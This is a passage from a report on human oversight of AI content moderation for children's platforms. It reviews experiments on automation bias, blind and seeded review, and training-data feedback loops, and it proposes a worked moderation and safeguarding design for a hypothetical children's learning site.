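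Participants judged about two-thirds of the statements correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by rejecting all seven without reading them. They caught 82% of misprints and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that could not be spotted without applying the rules on the screen. Many moderation mistakes are of this last kind. For example, deciding whether "you should quit" is bullying means applying a rule to a situation. But every participant saw the AI's answers, so we can't tell how many mistakes they missed because they trusted the AI and how many because the rules were hard.

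Having to type in the right figure made people reject fewer statements, including wrong ones. Their accuracy didn't suffer (68%, compared with 66% for those who only clicked), because they also rejected fewer correct statements. On a children's site, though, the kind of mistake also matters. If a moderator can confirm a flag with one click but has to write a paragraph to overturn it, more innocent children will probably be punished. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct them. A simpler option would be to ask moderators for the same short reason whether they confirm a flag or overturn it.

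Neither the bonus nor the first three statements made a clear difference, but participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, the sceptics caught more of the AI's mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct statements. This doesn't prove that making moderators more sceptical would help, because the researchers measured attitudes but didn't change them.

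### Teachers and a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an algorithm had. The mark was always wrong, because the work deserved either 8 or 2. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the right mark.

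When the suggested mark was too low, teachers' own marks differed from the correct mark by an average of 1.38 points if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and by 1.58 points, about 14% more, if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%.

When the suggested mark was too generous, the gap was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, in an analysis of all the teachers together, the AI label had a different effect on harsh marks than on generous ones.

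A false flag is also a harsh mistake about a child, so this result is worrying for platforms that send flags to teachers. But each teacher marked only one exercise, without time pressure, and no real pupil received the mark.

Teachers also left much of the error uncorrected when they thought a colleague had made it. A platform that asks for a second opinion should therefore hide the first moderator's decision as well as the software's.

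The teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, but "distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that sceptical crowdworkers did better, because Beck's team compared people with different attitudes to AI, while the Greek experiment compared an AI label with a human one. The effect in Greece was clearest among teachers who were confident with technology, which fits the crowdworker result.

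### Professional moderators

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each judged three sets of 800 posts. In one set they saw only the post. In another they also saw the rule it had supposedly broken, and in the third they saw the offending words highlighted and labelled, for example as the target of an insult. In every set, 10% of the posts broke no rule. Another 10% were real breaches, but any explanation shown with them was wrong.

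Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on innocent posts and those with wrong explanations. This is reassuring, because wrong explanations had persuaded crowdworkers in an earlier experiment that Calabrese and colleagues cite. Highlighting saved 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4% of the time, while quoting the rule saved no time.

Overall accuracy was a poor measure here because nine in ten posts were breaches. A moderator who confirmed every post as a breach without reading it would have been 90% accurate. Without explanations, the moderators' accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%. The separate result for innocent posts is more informative, but it is based on only 80 posts per moderator in each set.

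AI advice can also reduce people's own biases. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 participants judge real disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Without advice, participants tended to favour the more powerful side. The researchers based suggestions on real moderators' judgements and labelled them as AI advice. These suggestions reduced most of the biases but strengthened or introduced a few. On a children's site, an older pupil who confidently quotes the rules might have a similar advantage over a younger one, so hiding the AI's advice could leave reviewers more biased.

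### Too much trust or too little

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

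Other experiments found the opposite problem. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. In the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, fact-checkers often overruled the AI when its confidence was high.

Part of the difference may come from how often the AI was right. If a reviewer accepts 80% of an AI's yes-or-no answers, whether they are right or wrong, here is what happens to 100 answers from a good AI and from a poor one.

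| AI's accuracy | Right answers that the reviewer rejects | Wrong answers that the reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 4 |
| 60% | 12 | 32 |

The reviewer seems too suspicious of the good AI and too trusting of the poor one, despite treating both the same way. Experiments with many planted mistakes are therefore likely to find that reviewers trust the AI too much.

The results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence was weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other studies used crowdworkers, who may have had little reason to check the AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dratsch's radiologists were doing their usual work and a bonus didn't help Beck's crowdworkers. According to the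 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A platform therefore can't assume that its moderators will behave like the people in any one experiment.

The same person can make both mistakes. The radiologists who gave the AI too little weight also treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen. A moderator might think a comment is rude because it contains "trash", then see that the software gave it a high score because of the same word. The score adds little new evidence, but she may feel much more certain. Radiologists improved when they got information that the AI didn't have, which supports showing moderators the earlier messages.

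### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to ask for it before showing the AI's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible problems. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.

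Those who judged first accepted 65% of the problems that the AI flagged, while those who saw its answers immediately accepted 71%. On the problems that radiologists usually agree about, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. With these figures, judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The differences are small and the experiment had few participants, so the one-third threshold is only a rough guide.

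In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, it would make sense for reviewers to judge the 200 doubtful comments, most of which were innocent, before seeing the AI's answer. There is less reason to do this for the 40 highest-scoring comments, nearly all of which were breaches, unless the penalty is a ban and a wrongful ban does much more harm than a missed one.

Radiologists took about 190 seconds per X-ray whether they judged it before or after seeing the AI's answer. The main drawback of judging first was that they revised only 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. They also found the AI less useful. A platform might therefore do better to send disagreements to another moderator than to ask the same one to reconsider.

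Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a similar trial with 70 doctors. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion, so they did use its advice. The difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The doctors who answered first also saw a summary of where they and the AI disagreed, which may have made it easier to reconsider.

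In this trial, the researchers told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but they found signs that the answer had influenced it anyway. A platform can avoid this by storing the AI's decision before the moderator starts reviewing.

Another weakness of hiding the score is that moderators still know the software flagged a comment if the queue contains only flagged comments. Mixing in some unflagged comments would make moderators less certain, and could also reveal breaches that the software missed.

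### Why agreement rates can't reveal rubber-stamping

A manager can't reliably detect rubber-stamping by counting how often moderators agree with the software, because a team that reviews each case carefully can have the same agreement rate as one that doesn't.

Suppose the first team gets 1,000 flags, of which 200 are wrong. The moderators confirm half of the flags without checking them. When they do check a wrong flag, they catch it 85% of the time, and they never overturn a correct one. They therefore check 100 of the wrong flags and reverse 85. The children in the other 115 cases are wrongly punished.

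The second team has better software, which gets only 100 of its 1,000 flags wrong. Its moderators check every flag, and they also reverse 85 of those errors and miss 15.

| | Half the flags checked | Every flag checked |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong flags reversed | 85 | 85 |
| Wrong actions that survive | 115 | 15 |
| Agreement with the software | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Seeded wrong flags reversed | 42.5% | 85% |

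Both teams agree with the software on 915 of the 1,000 flags. The agreement rate depends on both the software's accuracy and the moderators' care, so a manager can't use it to judge whether moderators are careful without knowing how often the software is wrong.

Medicine has the same difficulty. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online appointments in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. According to the review, this figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the clinicians had already seen the list.

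Recording how long moderators take helps only a little. A one-second decision is suspicious, but a moderator can also leave a comment on the screen for a minute without thinking about it. Beck's team found almost no correlation between participants' total time and their accuracy.

### Seeded items

Seeded items separate the two teams because the platform's staff already know the correct answers. A senior moderator adds an innocent comment to the queue, where it looks like any other flag. The team that checks half its flags will reverse about 42.5% of the seeded comments, and the team that checks every flag will reverse about 85%. With 40 seeded comments, that is about 17 reversals compared with 34, a difference too large to be luck.

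The seeded mistakes need to be as hard to catch as the real ones. A moderator who recognizes every harmless comment that mentions a "killer whale" may still fail to recognize a joke between friends. In Beck's experiment, a test made only of misprints would have greatly overstated how well people caught mistakes they needed the rules to find.

The platform also needs to include real breaches in the test, because moderators who dismiss flags too readily, as Gaggle's hurried contractors may have done, would score well if every item were innocent.

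Several people have to agree beforehand on the right answer for each seeded item, and reviewing 40 items at a minute each takes 40 minutes that moderators could have spent on real reports. The software must also prevent seeded items from triggering real mutes or emails to parents. It seems fair to tell moderators that the queue contains tests without saying which items they are. Beck and colleagues suggest spreading deliberately wrong items throughout a task, but they haven't tested whether this makes people more careful.

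### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another moderator judges a real item without seeing the software's verdict or the first moderator's decision. A senior moderator settles any disagreement. These reviews can catch mistakes that nobody thought to include among the seeds.

Each team in the example confirmed 915 flags. A random sample of 50 of these would contain about six wrong actions for the team that checked half its flags, and about one for the team that checked them all. If the second moderator also catches 85% of mistakes, the review would find about five in the first team's sample and probably one or none in the other's. At two minutes an item, reviewing each sample would take an hour and 40 minutes, plus time to settle disagreements.

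Agreement between the two moderators would mean much less if both had seen the software's answer. The radiologists in Fogliato's study agreed with each other more when they saw the AI's answers from the start, scoring 0.55 compared with 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%.

Even independent reviewers can share a weakness, such as not knowing Portuguese slang. A second review also means another stranger reads what a child wrote. For disclosures of abuse, a small sample and a specially trained reviewer would be better.

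### Enough time to disagree

None of these checks gives moderators enough time to review each item properly. Reviewing 1,000 flags takes about three hours and 20 minutes at Gaggle's rate of 12 seconds an item, and nearly 17 hours at a minute each. The right pace depends on the item, and even the Snapchat moderators, who judged short posts, averaged anywhere from under 7 seconds to 45 seconds a post.

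If staff have time to check only 500 of 1,000 flags properly, sending them all 1,000 only puts a moderator's name on 500 decisions the software made. Unless the law requires a person to review every flag, the platform could instead send staff the 500 where a person would help most and openly treat the rest as automated.

A daily limit might also reduce tiredness, although these experiments were too short to test that. Paying moderators by the item would work against the limit.

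### When confirmed mistakes become training data

Roblox and Gaggle train their software on moderators' decisions. When a moderator on such a platform confirms a wrong flag, the innocent comment enters the training data as a breach. The team that checked half its flags would add 115 such comments.

That number can understate the effect, because software tends to repeat the same mistake. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people who correct a machine's labels leave more systematic errors than people who label from scratch. Random errors partly cancel out in a large collection, but software trained on systematic ones learns a false rule.

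For example, 40 of the wrong flags might be on children's comments about killing monsters in a game. If the moderators confirm 20 without looking and miss the error in three of the 20 they check, 23 of the 40 enter the training data as breaches. The new version, if trained only on these labels, would give such comments a score of about 0.58. If the moderators had checked all 40, six would have had the wrong label, and the score would be about 0.15.

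In the earlier example with an imperfect moderator, software acted alone above about 0.56. The new version would therefore remove comments about killing monsters without asking anyone, and moderators couldn't correct the mistake. A test based on the same moderators' labels wouldn't reveal the problem either.

Even human labels, such as those Roblox used to test its voice model, can repeat the AI's mistakes if the labelers saw its answers first. A platform should record whether each moderator judged an item before or after seeing the AI's answer, and test new versions of the AI only on items that people judged independently. It can train on the other decisions but should give them less weight. Independent labels cost more, so a small platform may have only a few hundred and should save them for testing.

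## A worked design for a learning platform

This design is for a hypothetical platform where children aged 8 to 13 write stories, build small games and comment on each other's work. Each child also has a private chat with an AI tutor, but children can't message each other privately. On a typical day they produce about 40,000 comments, projects and messages to the tutor.

The platform is invented, and its moderation design is this report's own proposal. Each part of the design draws on the cases, laws and experiments above, but nobody has tested the parts together.

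### Who decides what

| Decision | Automatic step | Human step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details in a comment or project | Block it, give the reason and let the child edit it | Check a sample each week | Under a second |
| Clearly abusive words | Block them, give the reason and let the child edit them or mark them as a quotation | Review quotations and reported mistakes | Under a second, then four hours for a quotation |
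| A comment that may be unkind | Publish it and add it to the queue | Decide whether to remove it | Four hours |
| A doubtful image or project | Hold it and tell the child that a person will look | Publish it, limit who can see it or reject it | Four hours, or mid-morning after a night |
| A threat, or a request for a child's address | Hold it and alert the reviewer on duty | Decide whether anyone is in danger | 15 minutes |
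| A message about suicide or self-harm | Send a supportive reply and call trained staff | Read the chat and get help for the child | Seconds for the reply, 15 minutes for a person |
| A ban, or a mute of more than an hour | Pause the account's comments for up to an hour during live abuse | Decide the penalty | An hour during live abuse, otherwise two days |
| A sensitive notice to an adult | None, unless staff miss an urgent deadline | Decide whether to send it, to whom and with how much detail | An hour if a child may be in danger, otherwise a day |
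| A report to the police or a child-protection body | Save the evidence, and report close matches to a checked list of known abuse images | Decide on all other reports, unless the law requires one | At once if danger is immediate, otherwise the legal limit |
| An appeal | Confirm that it has arrived | Have someone new to the case decide it | Three days |

The operator sets the thresholds with the cost rule from the fact-checking section, using separate costs for each kind of breach.

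The platform also needs a plan for missed review deadlines. A project whose review is late stays on hold and moves to the front of the queue. If nobody has answered an urgent call about a pupil within an hour, software alerts the person responsible for child protection at her school. If she has a family account, the software instead keeps calling other trained staff, because a parent may be the danger.

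Schools in England call that person the designated safeguarding lead. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards, says suppliers should collect the lead's contact details during setup and confirm them before switching the product on. This avoids Khanmigo's problem of an empty administrator list.

### What software does alone

If a child types a phone number, software blocks the comment and shows the message "This looks like a phone number. Take it out and you can post your comment." The Department for Education expects the explanation to be immediate and in words that suit the child's age. The child then fixes the comment, and nobody else needs to be told.

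Outschool, which sells live online classes for children, describes a similar approach in *Learner Content Moderation*. The company removes personal details and emails the parent, but doesn't penalise the child, because children naturally want to tell their friends about themselves. The design here leaves out the email because the number never appeared.

For swearing, bullying and other "problem" content, Outschool emails the parent after the first removal and adds a personal explanation from its safety team after the second. After the third, it takes action on the account, with at least 24 hours' notice. The explanation and the notice are worth copying. But a platform shouldn't count automatic blocks towards a penalty unless a person has checked them. At the error rates in the first section's example, software in this design would wrongly block about eight comments a day, or 1,600 in a 200-day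 school year. Some children use slang that the software often misreads, and they could collect three blocks without breaking a rule.

Children will reword abusive comments to get them past the filter. After three blocked attempts in a few minutes, the software sends the comment to a reviewer instead of muting the child. The reviewer can usually tell whether the child is trying to post an insult or something harmless, such as the news that her goldfish died.

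### When a child writes about suicide

A child who tells the tutor that she wants to die gets a reply within seconds. Experts write the reply in advance, rather than leaving it to a language model. It might read, "This tutor is a computer program, so a trained person will read this chat and help. If you might get hurt soon, tell an adult near you or call the emergency number now." The screen shows her country's emergency number and a children's helpline.

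The wording follows several of the Department for Education's standards. The reply directs the child to human help, doesn't suggest keeping the problem secret and doesn't use "I", which might make the program seem like a person. The National Suicide Prevention Alliance's *Responding to suicidal content online* (2021), a British guide for online communities, includes example responses and an emergency flow chart that the experts could adapt for children.

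At the same time, software calls a trained member of staff. OpenAI has a comparable process for adults who nominate a friend or relative to contact in a crisis. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then assess the situation. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. It therefore seems possible for a well-staffed service to open the chat within fifteen minutes and decide whom to tell within an hour, though OpenAI's stated target doesn't show how often it meets it.

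The member of staff may contact the safeguarding lead, a parent or the emergency services. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports community moderators, advises great caution before calling the police about self-harm, because police involvement often increases the risk, particularly for disabled, LGBTQ+ and other marginalised people. This is a good reason not to automate calls to the police. But a child who has already taken pills needs an ambulance immediately.

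Some of these alarms will be false. A girl writing about *Romeo and Juliet* may get a reply she doesn't need, but she can close it and carry on with her essay. The bigger drawback is that the alarm interrupts a trained person, who should be able to recognise the play in a minute or two.

### The reviewer's file

The reviewer opens an ordinary case without knowing what the software concluded. The first part of the file contains the evidence:

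- the original comment, image or project, which the reviewer can play if it is a game
- the surrounding conversation, including what the same children wrote to each other earlier
- the assignment, if there is one
- the child's age band, such as 8–10, but not a name or birthday
- the language, so that a fluent reviewer gets the case
- the exact wording of the rule, with an example of something it allows and something it forbids.

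The reviewer then records a first judgement by selecting the broken rule, "no rule broken" or "can't tell" from a list. This step borrows from *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, in which reviewers must select a label themselves rather than just approve or reject the AI's. Unlike this design, Kaleidoscope shows reviewers the AI's label before they choose.

The reviewer sees the AI's verdict and reasons, the child's past sanctions and the number of user reports only after saving that judgement. The platform hides the report count until then because a group of children can organise reports against someone.

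The order comes mainly from forensic science. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) recommends that investigators start with the actual evidence and form their own hypothesis before hearing anyone else's. They should get background information later, and only if they need it. Dror argues that experience and willpower don't protect people from bias, so hiding the score from moderators will probably work better than telling them to ignore it.

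Past sanctions may be even more misleading than a score. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 American adults to compare a photograph of a criminal with photographs of three other people, all presumably innocent. In one task, they chose one of the three at random and described that person as having committed similar crimes. That person received 51% of the mistaken identifications, compared with the 33% expected from an even split.

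In the other task, the researchers gave each face a random confidence score from an imaginary computer program. Faces with high scores seemed more similar to the criminal, but participants weren't more likely to pick them. The two tasks used different faces and may have differed in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that a person's record is more misleading than a score. The participants also weren't professionals. Still, a moderator who reads "two previous bans for bullying" before an ambiguous joke may well be more likely to judge the joke as bullying.

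Past sanctions matter for the separate decision of what penalty to give. Earlier messages belong in the first part of the file because they can change what a comment means. For example, "Nice game" is cruel if the same boy has posted it sarcastically under every project a classmate has made.

After seeing the AI's judgement, a reviewer can add a note but can't overwrite their own first judgement, and the platform keeps both. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which a model was unsure. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but didn't clearly help when it was wrong. Reviewers on this platform also get cases where the software is unsure.

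If the reviewer and the AI disagree, a second reviewer judges the case from the first part of the file alone. If the two people agree, their decision stands. Otherwise, a senior moderator decides. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a similar method used in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third joins if they disagree. The paper cites research suggesting that double reading catches fewer missed tumours than one might hope, because the two readers tend to miss the same ones. A reviewer and the AI can also agree on the wrong answer, so the platform still needs blind second reviews of a random sample.

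When a reviewer sees that a child needs help but the AI hasn't detected it, staff act at once and do the second review afterwards. In an emergency, trained staff can open the whole file immediately, because they are trying to get the child help rather than deciding whether to punish her.

An AI summary never replaces the original messages. In a 300-message tutor chat, a summary such as "the child describes a stabbing" could leave out that she was retelling a novel. After making a first judgement from the originals, the reviewer can use a summary to find passages, provided each sentence in the summary links to the messages it describes.

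### Unflagged items in the queue

*Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of Reddit moderators, describes a queue filled by user reports and automatic flags, where every item looks suspicious even without a score. This design therefore adds 100 randomly chosen, unflagged items to the queue each day and displays them like the others.

That is too few unflagged items to remove the suspicion. Software flags about 800 doubtful items a day on this platform, so nearly nine in ten of the items reviewers see would still be flagged. Adding 800 unflagged items a day would make the split even but take 40 hours of review a day.

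Adding unflagged items could also make reviewers less alert. People miss more real cases when those cases are rare, as *How one block of trials influences the next* explains in a study of skin lesions. If 168 of the 800 flagged items are breaches, as in the first section's example, adding 100 unflagged items lowers the share of breaches from 21% to about 19%, and adding 800 lowers it to about 11%.

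Seeded breaches can also lead reviewers to raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe had volunteers search images for rare targets and added so many known examples that the share of images with a target rose from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. The volunteers were looking for simple shapes, but the result is a reason to keep seeded items rare. This design uses only 20 a day, a mix of breaches and innocent items.

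The main benefit of unflagged items is that they reveal what the software missed. Reviewers would see about 3,000 in a month. Suppose they find six breaches, or 0.2%. Software leaves about 39,000 items a day unflagged, so it is probably missing about 78 breaches. If the platform catches 320 breaches a day through its flags, then:

Recall = 320 ÷ (320 + 78) = about 80%

This calculation is a version of the one in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which divides the number of violations a platform acts on by the estimated total number of violations. Because six is a small number, the true recall could be anywhere from about 65% to 92% by chance alone. Combining several months of data would narrow that range. Reviewers' mistakes would add further uncertainty.

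Looking outside the queue can reveal more violations than the operator expected. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that Reddit's moderators removed one in 20 comments that broke widely shared norms in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. Many of those violations were minor, and a children's platform with a filter should do much better, but its operator couldn't tell from the queue whether it does.

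Random samples are no use for the rarest dangers. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) gives child safety as an example of a severe problem that is too uncommon to measure this way. If one message in 100,000 is an attempt at grooming, a sample of 3,000 a month would include about one every three years. For such rare dangers, the platform has to rely on children's reports, staff who pose as abusers to test the software, and careful study of every case it discovers late.

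### An essay, a hint and a request for an address

A 12-year-old shares a history project about racial segregation that quotes a slur from a 1950s newspaper. Software blocks the project and shows her the reason. She labels the word as a quotation, which puts the project on hold and sends it to a reviewer. Her teacher can still open and mark it, so she doesn't miss her deadline.

The reviewer sees the quotation marks, the paragraph condemning the newspaper, and the assignment, which told pupils to use sources from the period. The rule forbids slurs against people but allows quotations in schoolwork. The reviewer chooses "no rule broken" and then learns that the AI gave the essay a score of 0.94 for hate speech. A second reviewer, who doesn't see that score, also clears the essay. The reviewers let the pupil's class read the full text but mask the slur for everyone else because some users are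 only eight.

*Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026) quotes official guidance for England that filters shouldn't cause "unreasonable restrictions as to what children can be taught". A filter that only looked for slurs would have stopped a child from doing her homework properly. Some children will misuse the quotation button, but they gain little because nothing appears until a person has reviewed it.

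In the second case, a nine-year-old has finished her fractions and types to the tutor, "can i do more, dont want to go downstairs when hes been drinking". The message contains no swearing or mention of violence, and the software estimates only a 0.12 probability that it reveals danger at home. That is still high enough to send it to a trained reviewer, because missing an abused child is much worse than reading an innocent message.

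The tutor shouldn't try to investigate. Dror notes that interviewers in child abuse cases can ask suggestive questions that fit what they already believe, and a chatbot that asked "Does he hit you?" could do the same. The Department for Education also tells suppliers not to prompt children for personal disclosures. The tutor offers the child another exercise and tells her that a teacher or a helpline can help if she doesn't feel safe at home.

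The reviewer reads the whole chat and records possible danger at home. The AI's verdict was "no concern", but the notice goes to the safeguarding lead without waiting for the second review. It quotes the girl's exact words and gives the time she wrote them. Schools in England should be ready for such a notice. According to SWGfL, a British online safety charity, the 2026 statutory guidance requires the lead's role to include understanding monitoring systems, and staff training to cover how to escalate concerns.

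The platform doesn't email her parents. Parents can see which subjects their child has studied and for how long, but they can't open tutor chats, so hiding this one leaves no gap for them to notice. A parent may still make a legal request for the child's data, and a trained person would then have to check what is safe to release.

If she has a family account, the platform may not know her school. The reviewer then needs the number of the child-protection service where she lives, which the platform must look up before it accepts users from that area. The service may need more than a username to find her, so an operator that holds only a parent's email address can't do much to help her.

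In the third case, someone whose profile gives his age as 12 comments on a nine-year-old's game, "so cool!! what street do u live on, ill send u stickers". A filter that looks for addresses would miss this comment, so the platform needs a separate check for people asking for addresses, with a low threshold. Software holds the comment before the nine-year-old sees it and alerts the reviewer on duty.

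The reviewer can decide immediately that the comment breaks the rule, whatever the user intended. The response depends on what else the user has posted. If the user is a child who has offered stickers to one friend, a short explanation is enough. If the user has asked seven children under ten where they live, a trained investigator takes over, suspends the account and decides whether to report it to the police. The law in some countries may require that report.

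The usual explanation could warn an abuser that the platform has noticed him, but an honest child needs some explanation. The author therefore sees only "You can't ask for someone's address here," with no mention that a person is looking at the account. Staff also check whether any of the seven children answered and, if one did, contact an adult who can keep that child safe.

### How many reviewers

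Here is where a day's 1,200 reviews might come from.

| Kind of review | Number a day |
|---|---|
| Doubtful comments and tutor messages | 650 |
| Held images, projects and threats | 150 |
| User reports | 90 |
| Unflagged items | 100 |
| Second reviews | 150 |
| Appeals | 40 |
| Seeded items | 20 |
| Total | 1,200 |

The number of second reviews is based on the assumption that reviewers disagree with the AI about 15% of the time. At an average of three minutes each, 1,200 reviews take 60 hours, or six hours each for ten reviewers. If 1,100 of them take two minutes each, the other 100 can take 14 minutes each, which is enough to read a long chat or play a game to the end.

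Having ten reviewers on duty every day takes 70 shifts a week. If each person works five shifts, the platform needs 14 people, or about 16 to cover holidays and illness. It also needs a trained person on call at every hour, which adds at least four full-time staff unless the day team covers some of those hours. If each of those 20 people costs £40,000 a year, the total is £800,000 a year. For a platform with 400,000 children, that is £2 per child per year.

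Small changes to a threshold can have a large effect on staffing. If a lower threshold adds 400 doubtful comments a day, reviewing them takes another 20 hours, or more than three extra reviewers. *QUEST* (2021) describes software that simulates moderation queues, so an operator can estimate such effects before changing a threshold. A small platform could start with a spreadsheet. But averages don't show the rush after school, so the operator should test the plan against its busiest hour.

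### Delay, privacy and distressing work

Children, parents and staff will object to parts of this design, and the most common complaint will probably be about waiting. Software holds only about 150 of the day's 40,000 items for review. While a game is on hold, its author can keep working on it and her teacher can open it. The delay still matters to a child who wanted to show her friends on Friday evening, so the platform should tell her when to expect an answer. Publishing everything immediately would spare her the wait but risk showing a violent image to eight-year-olds.

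Privacy is a harder objection, especially for unflagged items, because reviewers read the words of children whom nobody suspects of anything. Unlike comments and projects, tutor chats are private, but the design samples them too because a missed disclosure there would do the most harm. Names are removed, only trained staff read the chats, and the operator tells children about the sampling when they first open the tutor. Some parents will reasonably think this goes too far, but without these samples the operator can't tell whether its software is missing children who ask for help.

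The Department for Education expects products to store only the data they need for monitoring and safeguarding, and to restrict access to authorised staff. Deleting everything quickly would make mistakes impossible to investigate, as happened at Gaggle. A reasonable compromise is to delete innocent sampled items after 90 days and keep serious cases for as long as child-protection rules require.

Notices can also reveal less by leaving out the conversation, as OpenAI's do. This would suit a message to a parent about a child who feels hopeless, but not a notice about the nine-year-old above, because a safeguarding lead needs her actual words to judge the danger.

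Reviewers also need protection. *Managing self-harm and suicide content online* (2021), from Samaritans, a British charity that supports people in distress, is meant to protect a site's employees as well as its users. In this design, only trained staff have to look at close matches to known abuse images, and they check a small sample. Reviewers spend six hours of an eight-hour shift on review, with no more than one hour on the most distressing cases. They can refuse a case without giving a reason, and the platform pays for counselling. The one-hour limit is a guess, and the operator should adjust it after asking the reviewers.

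Requiring reviewers to look at the original makes their work more distressing. A warning such as "may show self-harm" would prepare them, but it would also reveal the AI's verdict. The platform can avoid this by blurring every image, even harmless ones, until the reviewer clicks on it.

### What a small platform could drop first

A platform a tenth of this size would have 120 reviews a day, which is six hours' work for one person. It would still need more than one person, because somebody else has to decide appeals and second reviews, and nobody can be on call every night.

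The platform should first drop second reviews for single rude comments. If the reviewer and the AI disagree, the reviewer's decision stands, because staff can still restore or remove the comment later. The platform should keep second reviews for bans, notices to adults and police reports. Next, it could check unflagged items one day a week instead of every day, which would make its estimate of recall less precise but wouldn't leave any particular child waiting.

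After that, it is better to remove features than safeguards. When nobody is on duty, children could choose from ready-made comments such as "I like the music" or "How did you make this?", which need no review. The platform could also switch off image uploads, or let only a child's own class see new projects until the next morning.

The on-call service for suicide and abuse should be the last thing an operator cuts. Several small platforms could share one, or a school could agree to take the calls during the day. An operator that can't arrange either should close the tutor at night and show a helpline number instead, so that a child who needs help at midnight can still reach a person.
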